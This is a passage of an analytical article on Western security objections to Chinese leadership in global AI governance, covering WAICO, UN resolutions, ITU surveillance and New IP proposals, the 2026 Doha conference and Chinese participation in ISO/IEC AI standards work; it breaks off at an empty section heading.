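# Security-based objections to Chinese leadership in global AI governance

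## China's proposals and the four objections to them

Global AI governance means setting rules, technical standards and institutions for artificial intelligence across national borders. Much of it so far consists of non-binding texts, such as summit declarations and UN General Assembly resolutions, and no single body has authority over the field. Since 2023 the Chinese government has put forward a set of principles, a UN resolution, an action plan and finally an organisation based in Shanghai. Chinese leaders describe these initiatives as a way to give developing countries a share of the technology and a voice in its rules. Many Western officials and analysts argue for keeping a distance from them on security grounds, though their specific concerns differ.

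### The proposals in order

- October 2023: China launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short statement of principles from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In it the government backed equal rights to develop AI for every country, whatever its social system, and talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.
- July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a non-binding resolution that China had sponsored. It concerns help for poorer countries with skills, infrastructure and access to AI.
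- September 2024: China's foreign minister followed with a capacity-building plan, which Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, set out as ten actions. Among them were cooperation on infrastructure and ten workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), whose thirteen points extend the 2023 principles to data, computing infrastructure, standards and safety testing. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.
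- July 2026: Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The rivalry was still fairly polite in 2024, when the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI. The General Assembly adopted the US-led resolution, its first on AI, in March with China among the 123 co-sponsors, and the United States backed China's resolution in July. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary. A year later, Washington's tone had changed.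 The Trump administration's national AI strategy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), came out three days before the Chinese plan and has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* (Just Security) notes that the Chinese plan names no other country.

### What "leadership" can mean

A government can lead by hosting an organisation, drafting texts that others sign, setting technical standards, training foreign officials or supplying the technology. China does some of each. It hosts WAICO, drafted the 2024 resolution and, in the 2025 action plan, backs a larger role for the standards organisations ITU, ISO and IEC. It has outlined some 5,000 training places through cooperation centres in regional forums, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Chinese companies also supply models that anyone can download.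 One of these, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out just before the Shanghai conference and ranked third on a widely watched index in August 2026.

Some analysts reasonably treat all of this as one package. Chatham House argues that China's diplomacy would have little effect without good models behind it. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* (2025), by the China specialist Kenton Thibaut, describes how Huawei sells governments an "AI in a Box", often with financing and its own follow-up training, which promotes Chinese approaches to governing technology.

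But a government can decide on each part of Chinese leadership separately. A state that stays out of WAICO can still download Kimi K3, so staying out does not reduce dependence on Chinese models. A state can also send a delegate to Shanghai and buy its data centres from suppliers outside China. Drafting gives China limited influence, because a text that needs consensus has to satisfy the other side. The 2024 resolution contains repeated commitments to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and the United States co-sponsored it, Bloomberg (2024) reported. Evidence of a hidden access point in a router is not relevant to leadership in drafting such texts.

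### Digital sovereignty, and who gets a seat

Digital sovereignty, or cyber sovereignty, is one of two ideas that run through nearly every version of the security case. In Chinese usage, it means each state's right to control its own networks, data and technology without outside interference. Under the 2023 initiative, this means that suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where they sell AI, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Both a small state worried about foreign platforms and a government that wants to censor its citizens without foreign criticism can read this as protection. That breadth is a large part of the principle's appeal and most of what critics dislike about it.

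American officials also use the word "sovereignty." In a speech in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, urged governments to pursue "real AI sovereignty" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He meant owning and using the best available technology, preferably American, with data and infrastructure under national control. The Chinese usage emphasizes the state's authority over what happens inside its borders, while the American usage emphasizes a country's capacity to run good systems there.

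The other idea concerns who takes part. In intergovernmental, or multilateral, governance, states negotiate and decide, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers and civil-society groups. The internet developed largely under the multistakeholder model, with American backing. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, recounts that China had to accept those norms in the 1990s and kept its international engagement narrow as a result. Basu adds that the liberal regime benefited Western companies as well as reflecting democratic values. Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa also opposed the role of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, because they feared American control of it.

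Who takes part matters for security because a rights group or an independent engineer can object to a surveillance provision that every government present might like. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council believes that China ultimately wants to replace the multistakeholder order with one centred on state control. The Chinese texts are more ambiguous. In the 2023 initiative, the government welcomes companies, research institutes and civil organisations, and the last point of the 2025 plan is titled "Building an inclusive multi-stakeholder governance model". Two points earlier, the same plan describes the UN as the "main channel" and a "multilateral" system built on respect for national sovereignty. Neither document specifies whether non-governmental participants would help make decisions or only join the discussion, and the critics' reading depends on which role they would have.

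### The objections as arguments

The best-known objection is that Chinese leadership spreads digital authoritarianism, meaning a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. Michael Caster, who works on China at the British human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, is a typical voice. China aims to "supplant the tenets of internet freedom" by expanding its own model, Caster said in ARTICLE 19's *China: The rise of digital repression in the Indo-Pacific*. Set out step by step, the argument goes like this:

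1. The Chinese government uses AI and control of information to police speech at home.
2. States that take its technology, training or legal advice tend to take the controls too.
3. Leadership in AI governance gives China more such channels and makes the controls look respectable.
4. Other states should therefore resist that leadership.

Few people outside the Chinese government dispute the first premise, so the objection depends mainly on the second. Supporting it would take a case in which Chinese training or sales led a government to adopt controls it would not otherwise have adopted. Caster's colleague Liu I-Chen suggests possible cases in an interview with Noubel (2025), *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law closely resembles China's 2017 law, including its requirements for real-name registration and domestic data storage.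 Indonesia's cyber agency signed a memorandum with a Chinese counterpart in 2017 that named cyber sovereignty as a principle, and joint training followed.

Similar controls in other countries don't prove Chinese influence, though, and the objection is weaker where a government already wanted the controls or where they appear without Chinese help. Basu, who shares much of the worry about Chinese intentions, thinks the worldwide spread of content controls mainly reflects domestic politics, and counts India among the democracies that block content and shut down the internet. Caster grants that local elites have their own motives, including development and a desire to copy Chinese methods of control. Chinese suppliers still bear some responsibility, since cheap and well-supported surveillance tools can make repression easier for a government already inclined to it, but the Chinese contribution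 is smaller than the word "spreads" implies.

The objection about technical standards is narrower. A standard is an agreed specification, for instance of what a facial recognition system records and in what format. Once buyers write a standard into their contracts, firms whose products already fit it have a head start. Critics worry that Chinese companies and officials bring standards bodies drafts that build in surveillance functions or match Chinese products, and that Chinese leadership would help those drafts become the world's defaults. In its strategy, which AGORA reproduces, the Trump administration objects to Chinese companies "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance". Speakers at an event held by the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a US-funded foundation, made a similar case, according to a NED summary.

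The word "attempting" matters here because a count of Chinese proposals shows only ambition. To show harm, a critic would need to show that members adopted a standard, that a Chinese contribution survived into the final text, that the contribution includes a provision favouring surveillance or a particular firm, and that buyers use the standard. Rejected or heavily amended drafts would count against the objection, as would standards that nobody follows. Even a proven case would be a better reason to send more engineers to the meetings than to leave them.

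Dependence is a separate problem because it can arise even if no country changes its laws or negotiates over a Chinese text. The premises are that Chinese companies supply models, networks and data centres at attractive prices, that replacing them later is costly, and that the Chinese government can use its companies' position to obtain data or apply pressure. Chinese-led bodies and training programmes increase this risk if they bring those companies more customers. Basu writes that firms such as Huawei already hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries, which gives China leverage, and mentions allegations of backdoors, or hidden means of access. One aim of the US strategy is to keep rivals from making American allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology".

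Evidence for this objection could include a documented transfer of data, a backdoor found by independent investigators, or a service that a supplier cut off in a political dispute. Evidence against it could include clean audits, customers who changed supplier without much trouble, and systems that work with no connection to China. A ministry that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines need not send data to anyone, though Basu warns that the model may still carry Chinese censorship. Access to future versions is less certain. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Ending downloads would not require a backdoor, and users who had built on those models would keep the old versions but might never get the new ones.

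Much of this applies to any foreign supplier. Thibaut observes that the American strategy is also meant to create dependence on American products. To show that Chinese supply is worse, a critic needs evidence beyond market share that the Chinese government has more power over its companies than other governments have over theirs, or would use that power in more damaging ways.

The last objection is that the Chinese government is using its governance texts to weaken US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which it wants removed. The texts contain passages against trade barriers and exclusive groups. On this view, the controls become harder to defend if other governments endorse such passages, so governments that support the controls should refuse. The strongest evidence for this suspicion comes from a Chinese official, Fu Cong. On the day the General Assembly adopted the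 2024 resolution, Fu attacked a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The resolution contains a call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu told reporters that the American measures did not foster an inclusive one, according to Lederer. Wang made a similar argument in September, saying that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate".

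Fu's remark is good evidence that Chinese diplomats use the language this way, although it was aimed at limits on investment rather than chip sales. A Chinese refusal to cooperate on AI safety until the controls were lifted would be stronger evidence. Events since then weaken the argument's other claim, that the phrase would constrain the United States. The United States co-sponsored the resolution, yet a year later its government called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for new controls on components of chipmaking machines. A government can also want chips and mean what it proposes about training or testing, so a self-interested motive is weak evidence against the proposal.

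All four objections assume that other states follow China's lead. In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing China's wider vision or backing its new institution, WAICO. Two months later 29 states signed up to WAICO, so the finding about the institution no longer holds. The finding about the vision may well still hold, since a state can join an organisation for the training places.

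### A different quarrel: whether to have global governance at all

The United States also holds a position that has little to do with China. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi, arguing that centralised control and bureaucracy would hold back adoption and that governance must be local. Axios (2025) reported that he had told the UN much the same in September 2025. This argument would apply equally to a body hosted by Switzerland and chaired by Canada, and it does not depend on whether Chinese products have backdoors or other security flaws.

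The two positions also lead to different actions. Countering Chinese influence inside an international body takes delegates, expertise and votes. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* contrasts the US strategy's goal of countering that influence with Kratsios's remarks at the UN, which showed a resolve to minimise the role of such bodies. Thibaut doubts that the State Department, facing deep staff cuts, still has the people to counter Chinese influence.

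## Chinese proposals at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in Geneva with 194 member states. It coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards for networks, and helps developing countries extend their networks. American officials who worry about Chinese influence over standards often point to the ITU, and much of the evidence dates from 2019. That year, journalists learned that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Huawei and its partners also presented "New IP", a plan to redesign the protocols that carry internet traffic. New IP never became a standard, and the ITU dropped a facial recognition draft in 2021, but it approved some other surveillance standards.

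### How the ITU makes a standard

A standard starts with a contribution, a paper in which a member proposes new work or new text. Companies as well as states can join the standards sector, so ZTE or Huawei can submit papers and send engineers in their own name. The papers go to a study group, a standing committee for a field such as multimedia. If the group decides to take up the subject, it opens a work item, appoints editors and revises the draft over several meetings until members can accept it. The ITU calls the finished standard a Recommendation.

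Most technical drafts go through the Alternative Approval Process. Once the study group has accepted a draft, the ITU posts it for four weeks, and it becomes a Recommendation if no member sends a substantive comment. Drafts with implications for policy or regulation take the slower Traditional Approval Process, which begins with a consultation of all member states. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. A single state can then block the text at the meeting, so a government that dislikes a surveillance draft can stop it if its delegate attends.

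ITU standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary. They still shape national and regional regulation, according to Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, and developing countries adopt them as policy more often than others do, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. A likely reason is that a small ministry may not have the engineers to write specifications for a city's camera network, but it can copy an ITU text into a regulation or a tender.

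The ITU also suits China. European and North American companies are very active in industry and engineering bodies such as 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. At the ITU, China can instead use its influence with African governments, many of which lack the resources to write standards themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*.

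World trade rules give international standards some further weight. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the regulation follows the standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that wants stricter rules than the international text may therefore have to explain why, although national security counts as a reason under the agreement. The trade rules do not oblige a country to buy cameras or to regulate them.

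A bad ITU standard would do most of its harm in countries that had little part in writing it. This is the more serious concern about Chinese drafts, but it applies only if the ITU adopts them.

### The surveillance drafts of 2019

According to leaked ITU documents that the *Financial Times* obtained, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The newspaper's article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* described the drafts as part of an effort to open new markets in the developing world.

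That is an ordinary commercial motive. China had long tried to base international standards on how its products already worked, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). The industry behind these drafts made them different. Axios pointed out that China had built up its facial recognition and surveillance companies partly to watch and subjugate the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country.

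Rights groups objected to the way the ITU works as well as to the companies. Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) quotes Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, who complained that the ITU's standards meetings have "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts." Engineers who specify a camera system will discuss image quality, storage and search, but without such experts present, nobody has the job of asking whether the police should need a warrant to search the footage. This criticism would apply equally to a draft from a French or American company.

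The facial recognition work failed. The ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* was probably one of the leaked drafts, since it covers the same subject and was in progress at the time. In March 2020, a few months after the leak, the ITU moved it to the Traditional Approval Process, which gave every member state a say and the power to block it. The study group agreed to stop work on it in April 2021. The ITU's entry for the draft gives no reason, but the publicity seems likely to have contributed to the change of approval process.

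Other surveillance standards got through:

- ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) came out in May 2019, before the leak. It covers systems that analyse large amounts of video, event and sensor data in order to retrieve footage, detect events and predict what will happen next.
- ITU's *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019) dates from that November and is in force. It replaced a version from 2009, so the ITU had been standardising video surveillance for a decade when the *Financial Times* published its story.
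- ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* is still a draft. The ITU carried it over into the study period that runs from 2025 to 2028, and it is on the faster approval route.

The ITU's public entries for these texts do not identify who proposed them, so a critic cannot count them as Chinese successes on that basis. They are better evidence for Ansari's complaint, because a standard for very large-scale video analysis became an international text, regardless of who wrote it, in meetings with hardly any rights experts present.

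It is also unclear how much the ITU's texts matter to the camera trade. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* acknowledges that manufacturers can turn to other specifications. The industry forum ONVIF has worked since 2008 on making security cameras from different brands work together, and by 2020 it had issued 22 service specifications. The International Electrotechnical Commission also has a working group on video surveillance. Chinese companies sold cameras and policing systems abroad throughout this period without an ITU facial recognition standard. Blocking the draft was worthwhile if it kept a poor default out of national regulations, but it did not stop these products from being used abroad.

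### New IP

The internet protocol (IP) is the set of rules by which networks address and forward small packets of data. Networks deliver each packet as best they can, without guaranteeing when it will arrive. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in which engineers take part as individuals, maintains the protocol. *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Internet Society, explains that anyone can join the IETF's discussions, that the IETF decides by consensus, and that companies adopt its protocols voluntarily. The Internet Society helps to fund the IETF, so it has an interest in where this work happens.

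In September 2019, Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and the Chinese industry ministry asked the ITU to begin a long-term study of a replacement. They made three technical claims.

- **Variety.** Future networks will link satellites, factory machines and tiny sensors whose needs differ too much for one address format. New IP would allow addresses of different lengths.
- **Timing.** Remote surgery, industrial control and holographic calls need data to arrive by a deadline, which best-effort forwarding cannot guarantee. New IP would let a packet carry instructions about the service it needs.
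- **Security.** The original internet had no built-in way to check who was sending a packet. New IP would put identity and trust into the network itself.

The security claim caused most of the alarm. A network that checks the sender of every packet could tie people's traffic to their identities. Huawei's engineers also described a way to shut off traffic from a given address, which they presented as a defence against attackers who flood a site with data. Critics thought a government could use it to cut off dissidents. Tews and Hogg (2025), in *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*, made the charge in its strongest form, writing that New IP would have replaced the open internet with a "government-controlled system designed for surveillance and censorship".

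"Designed for" goes further than the evidence. The 2019 presentation sketched goals but gave few specifications, and network engineers outside China have also looked for ways to verify senders and stop floods of traffic. China also does not need New IP to censor its own internet, since its system of filters and blocks, the Great Firewall, already works on top of ordinary IP. But the Great Firewall takes a great deal of money and staff to run. The more plausible danger was that standard equipment would come with the means to identify and cut off users, so a poorer government could have similar powers without building them. Whether New IP would have done this depended on choices its designers had not yet made, above all who would hold the identity records.

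In March 2020 the IETF sent the ITU a mainly technical reply, saying it saw no evidence that the existing protocols, which it continues to develop, could not meet the needs Huawei described. IPv6, the newer version of IP, already supplies an enormous number of addresses. Groups at the IETF and elsewhere were working on delivery within fixed time limits. Encryption and authentication can run on top of IP, where users and applications have more control over them. The IETF also warned that replacing the protocols wholesale with a top-down design would create separate networks that could not easily connect with the rest.

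This reply seems strong on the question of need, because Huawei had to show that gradual change would fail and its examples were services that hardly existed. The reply leaves open whether some of Huawei's ideas deserved research. But research did not require a mandate from the ITU, and the objection was partly to the choice of venue. States hold the formal power in the ITU, whereas at the IETF Huawei would have had to persuade the engineers who would implement its proposal.

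The ITU's members never agreed to take up New IP as a programme. Tews and Hogg write that China shelved it in the face of fierce opposition from Western governments. Parts of the idea later returned under other names, and in August 2026 the Internet Society still listed "alternative network models" among its concerns for the ITU's next major conference. It fears proposals that would break up the global internet and centralise control over routing and addressing in the ITU. New IP is good evidence that Chinese companies and officials wanted to move decisions about the internet's core into an organisation of states, but it is poor evidence that they can do so, because the other members did not go along.

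### How the cases entered American policy

The 2019 drafts were still shaping American policy six years later. In AGORA's copy of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy, the section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" lists the ITU with the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and ICANN. Despite the heading, only one of the section's complaints is about China, and it concerns Chinese companies and standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The others are about burdensome regulation and "vague 'codes of conduct'" that promote a cultural agenda the administration dislikes. The section gives no example of a Chinese draft that became a standard, and the ITU had stopped work on its facial recognition text four years earlier.

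The administration's remedy is fairly moderate. It told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Two senior members of Congress took the same position. On 9 March 2026, Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026), wrote to President Trump that China "seeks to sideline the United States" in telecommunications and technology standards bodies. They feared that allies would then turn to Chinese suppliers. Yet they called American participation in the ITU essential and asked the administration to support the American candidates in ITU elections. They also welcomed the decision to attend the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, which will set frequencies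 and technical rules for next-generation mobile networks and satellites, even though it will take place in Shanghai. The letter is about markets and radio spectrum and does not mention AI or facial recognition.

Arielle Roth heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that handles telecommunications policy. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute Communications Forum*, Roth (2026) said that if authoritarian governments dominate standards bodies, AI and the next generation of mobile networks, they can "embed surveillance, censorship, and centralized control" in the networks. She also warned against turning the ITU into a "centralized 'internet regulator'".

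Roth gave no example of a standard in which this had already happened. In the same speech, she also said that some of the most significant threats to free speech come from countries that claim to share America's democratic values, and she criticised internet laws in the European Union, Britain, Australia and Canada. The United States would need the support of those governments to stop another proposal like New IP.

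Roth told Congress in June that the agency had stepped up its work in 3GPP and other standards bodies (*Written Statement of Arielle Roth*, 2026). She said she had also encouraged like-minded countries to seek chairs at the Shanghai conference and called for guarantees from China, as host, that American delegates could attend without fear of surveillance or interference. Such guarantees address a specific security risk, which makes them easier to defend than a general suspicion of Chinese drafts.

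In Ghana, NTIA also trained officials from more than 20 African countries on satellites and the international rules that affect them. Roth told Congress that such work is "essential to advancing U.S. interests", since Africa is one of the largest voting blocs at the radio conference. Critics often treat China's training of foreign officials as a channel of political influence, but Roth was open about wanting influence too. Any relevant difference lies in what the trainers teach and what the resulting votes support.

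The strongest part of the American case may be China's share of leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees. By 2021 China held more than 30 per cent of them and the United States less than 8 per cent, according to Tews and Hogg. A chair can decide when a paper comes up for discussion and judge when a meeting has reached consensus. Tews and Hogg attribute much of the gap to Western companies, which cut travel budgets after the 2008 recession, and recommend paying for American engineers to take part. They do not connect the Chinese chairs with any particular standard that was adopted, so their figures show only an opportunity for influence. Even so, the funding they recommend would be an inexpensive precaution.

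### The elections of November 2026

The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years to elect the ITU's leaders and decide what it should work on. Only states vote, while companies and civil society groups attend as observers. The latest conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026.

ITU member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, to a second term as secretary-general. Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reports that she had no opponent and received 164 of the 173 votes cast. China did not field a candidate for the top post, which is some evidence against the claim that it is trying to take over the ITU.

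China did well in elections for less visible posts. It kept the seat on the 48-member Council that it has held since 1972, and its candidate Cheng Jianjun won another term on the Radio Regulations Board, according to Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026). The board's 12 members interpret the radio rules and help settle disputes over interference, but they have no role in writing AI standards. Cheng is now vice-chair and is due to chair the board in 2027, the year of the Shanghai conference.

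These results are evidence against a Chinese takeover, but weaker evidence about standards, which are written by study groups rather than the secretary-general. Bogdan-Martin's predecessor, the Chinese engineer Zhao Houlin, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022. Chinese companies proposed both New IP and the facial recognition drafts during his tenure, but New IP stalled and the ITU abandoned its facial recognition text while he was still in office. A friendly secretary-general was evidently not enough to overcome the consensus rule. Likewise, Bogdan-Martin's re-election does not guarantee that the next surveillance draft will fail.

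### What Doha decided on AI and the internet

The dispute over AI in Doha differed from what American warnings about China would suggest. The ITU's AI mandate rests on Resolution 214, which the United States helped write and the 2022 conference adopted. The resolution grew partly out of Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), a draft resolution for that conference, and partly out of a European text. Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed a further resolution on the subject, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024). The United States therefore sought a larger role for the ITU in AI standards before China included that aim in its 2025 action plan.

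By 2026 Washington wanted to narrow the ITU's mandate on AI. Its proposal for Doha would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214, removed references to shared concerns, and forbidden ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who opposed the change, described it in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* and called the five rival proposals modest. One of the five came jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. It is hard to describe that proposal as a tool of Chinese security policy, because India and Viet Nam both have serious territorial disputes with China.

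The proposed American ban would have affected work already under way. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the secretary-general listed "Standards and Policy" as one of three categories of the organisation's AI activities. The proposal fits the Trump administration's general rejection of global AI governance, and would have blocked European ideas about AI ethics as well as Chinese ones.

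*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments in Doha agreed that the ITU should promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards for more efficient and resilient networks, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit. The announced AI priorities do not mention regulation or ethics, possibly because of American pressure or because the announcement was brief. The priorities keep the ITU working on AI standards, as China wanted and as the United States had also wanted in 2022 and 2024. However, committees at ISO and IEC write most general AI standards.

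Less is public about internet governance. Before the conference, governments submitted proposals on the ITU's role in internet addresses, the security of domain names and the fees that networks charge each other for traffic. Governments also disagreed about the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services. Talks to update it in 2012 split over provisions on the internet, and the United States and many of its allies refused to sign the revised version. Some governments now wanted to reopen the treaty, while others wanted to end the review of it. A group of African countries submitted an amendment on the review two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other governments besides China's are also pressing for a larger ITU role, and some of them have their own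 complaints about how the internet works for them.

Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions. The ITU's closing announcement did not explain what happened to the internet proposals, and only authorised users can open the provisional text, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes. Until the ITU publishes the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it gained any new authority over the internet, or whether any part of the American ban on AI governance work survived.

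Earlier attempts to widen the ITU's role had mostly failed. At the 2022 conference, American negotiators prevented the more ambitious changes to the main resolution on internet networks, according to USCIB, an American business association that attended. Roth complained of similar proposals at the UN's review of internet policy in December 2025, but the General Assembly concluded that review by reaffirming the multistakeholder model and making permanent the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society take part alongside governments.

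## AI standards and safety tests

ISO and IEC develop general AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. Americans hold its top posts. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), Wael Diab has chaired the committee since it was founded, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) supplies the committee manager. ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Chinese experts lead two of the committee's five working groups and several of its projects, including one on the risks of generative AI.

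Critics worry that Chinese drafters will write political controls into standards and safety tests that other countries then use. At least one Chinese safety test contains such controls, but there is much less evidence that they have reached SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards.

### How SC 42 decides

Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. National bodies nominate experts, many of them company engineers, who write the texts in working groups. A country that wants a new standard files a form with a scope, an outline and a proposed project leader, and the members vote on whether to begin. The project leader, or editor, then prepares drafts and works through other countries' comments.

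Under ISO (2020), a full international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members in a twelve-week ballot, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If 40 countries voted, 11 negative votes would defeat the draft. Under the ISO/IEC directives, most other decisions need only a simple majority of the participating members who vote. No country, including China and the United States, has a veto in SC 42, whereas a single state can block a contested text at the ITU.

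At a meeting near Versailles in October 2024, the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 considered a proposal for a standard way of describing machine learning models, with Wanzhong Ma of China as the proposed editor. Britain and the United States objected and seven countries abstained, according to the committee's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The committee sent the proposal to a ballot anyway, and it was an approved project by the end of 2025.

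In a narrow sense, that was a Chinese win over American opposition. But Britain and the United States also objected that week to two Indian proposals, one on the reliability of AI systems and one on the quality of generative AI output. Australia joined them on both and Germany on one. Germany and Britain opposed a Korean proposal about documenting ethical implications. All three proposals also went to a ballot. The resolutions don't include reasons, but the objections seem to reflect impatience with new projects more than a security policy aimed at China.

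### A Chinese-led text from proposal to publication

One of the clearer cases is TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, whose editor was Xiaoqi Cao of China. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. The project began in August 2021, reached the draft stage in October 2023 and was published in April 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024).

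In TS 8200, "controllability" means that a person or another outside agent can step in when an AI system is about to do something wrong, though the word may suggest censorship. Designers have to work out at which points someone can observe the system's state and take over, how long the handover takes, what resources it requires, what happens if either side is uncertain during it, and how to test that it works. An American or European safety engineer could have proposed similar requirements.

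A Chinese editor also led ISO/IEC 5392, a full international standard on knowledge engineering (organising expert knowledge so that software can use it). Members voted on the final text between December 2023 and February 2024 (iTeh Standards, *Reference architecture of knowledge engineering*, 2023), and the standard came out in 2024.

A country can put a subject on the agenda, supply the editor and write the first draft. This is a real advantage because its companies will know the text early and can build to it. But the country can't easily keep a passage that other countries dislike, because their experts comment on every draft and the editor needs their votes. A requirement that models satisfy a government censor would have to get past delegations from Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States.

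### Counting Chinese influence

Many claims about Chinese influence rest on counts. The counts for SC 42 come mainly from SESEC, a project based in China that follows the country's standards work and is funded by the European Commission and its partners. SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) covers July 2025, and its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) updates the figures to December. The totals for all of ISO, whose hundreds of committees cover far more than AI, are older and come from *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, by Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023).

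| Measure | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered experts in SC 42 | 106 | July 2025 | SESEC |
| Working groups led in SC 42 | 2 of 5 | December 2025 | SESEC |
| SC 42 documents published under Chinese leadership | 6 | December 2025 | SESEC |
| SC 42 projects in development under Chinese leadership | 5 | December 2025 | SESEC |
| New proposals sent to ballot at one SC 42 meeting | 1 of 6 | October 2024 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
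| Editors reappointed at the same meeting | 2 of 27 posts | October 2024 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 |
| Committees joined across ISO | 668 (third place) | 2021 | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| Committee secretariats across ISO | 69 (sixth place) | 2021 | Sheehan and Feldgoise |

These figures show China as a large participant but not a dominant one. At the October 2024 meeting, India had three of the six new proposals, and Germany, Britain and Japan each had four of the reappointed editors. Across ISO, China held slightly fewer secretariats in 2021 than in 2016. China's share is highest in the working groups, where Chinese experts lead the two that cover data and computational methods.

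Only two of the six published documents are full standards. Two others are technical specifications, and two are technical reports, which set no requirements. The documents' subjects include data quality, measuring classifier performance, and computing devices for machine learning.

A rising number of Chinese proposals to international bodies may reflect government subsidies more than influence. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit, which has led to many weak proposals, most visibly at the ITU. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues in *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) that American national security officials misused participation data from 2019, treating more Chinese submissions as more Chinese influence because submissions are easy to count.

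However, a single well-prepared draft can shape a standard that the whole industry uses, yet that draft adds only one to the tally. The tally also doesn't measure how much standards are used. By July 2025, China had adopted only two SC 42 standards domestically, one on terminology and one on management systems.

### Capture or ordinary participation

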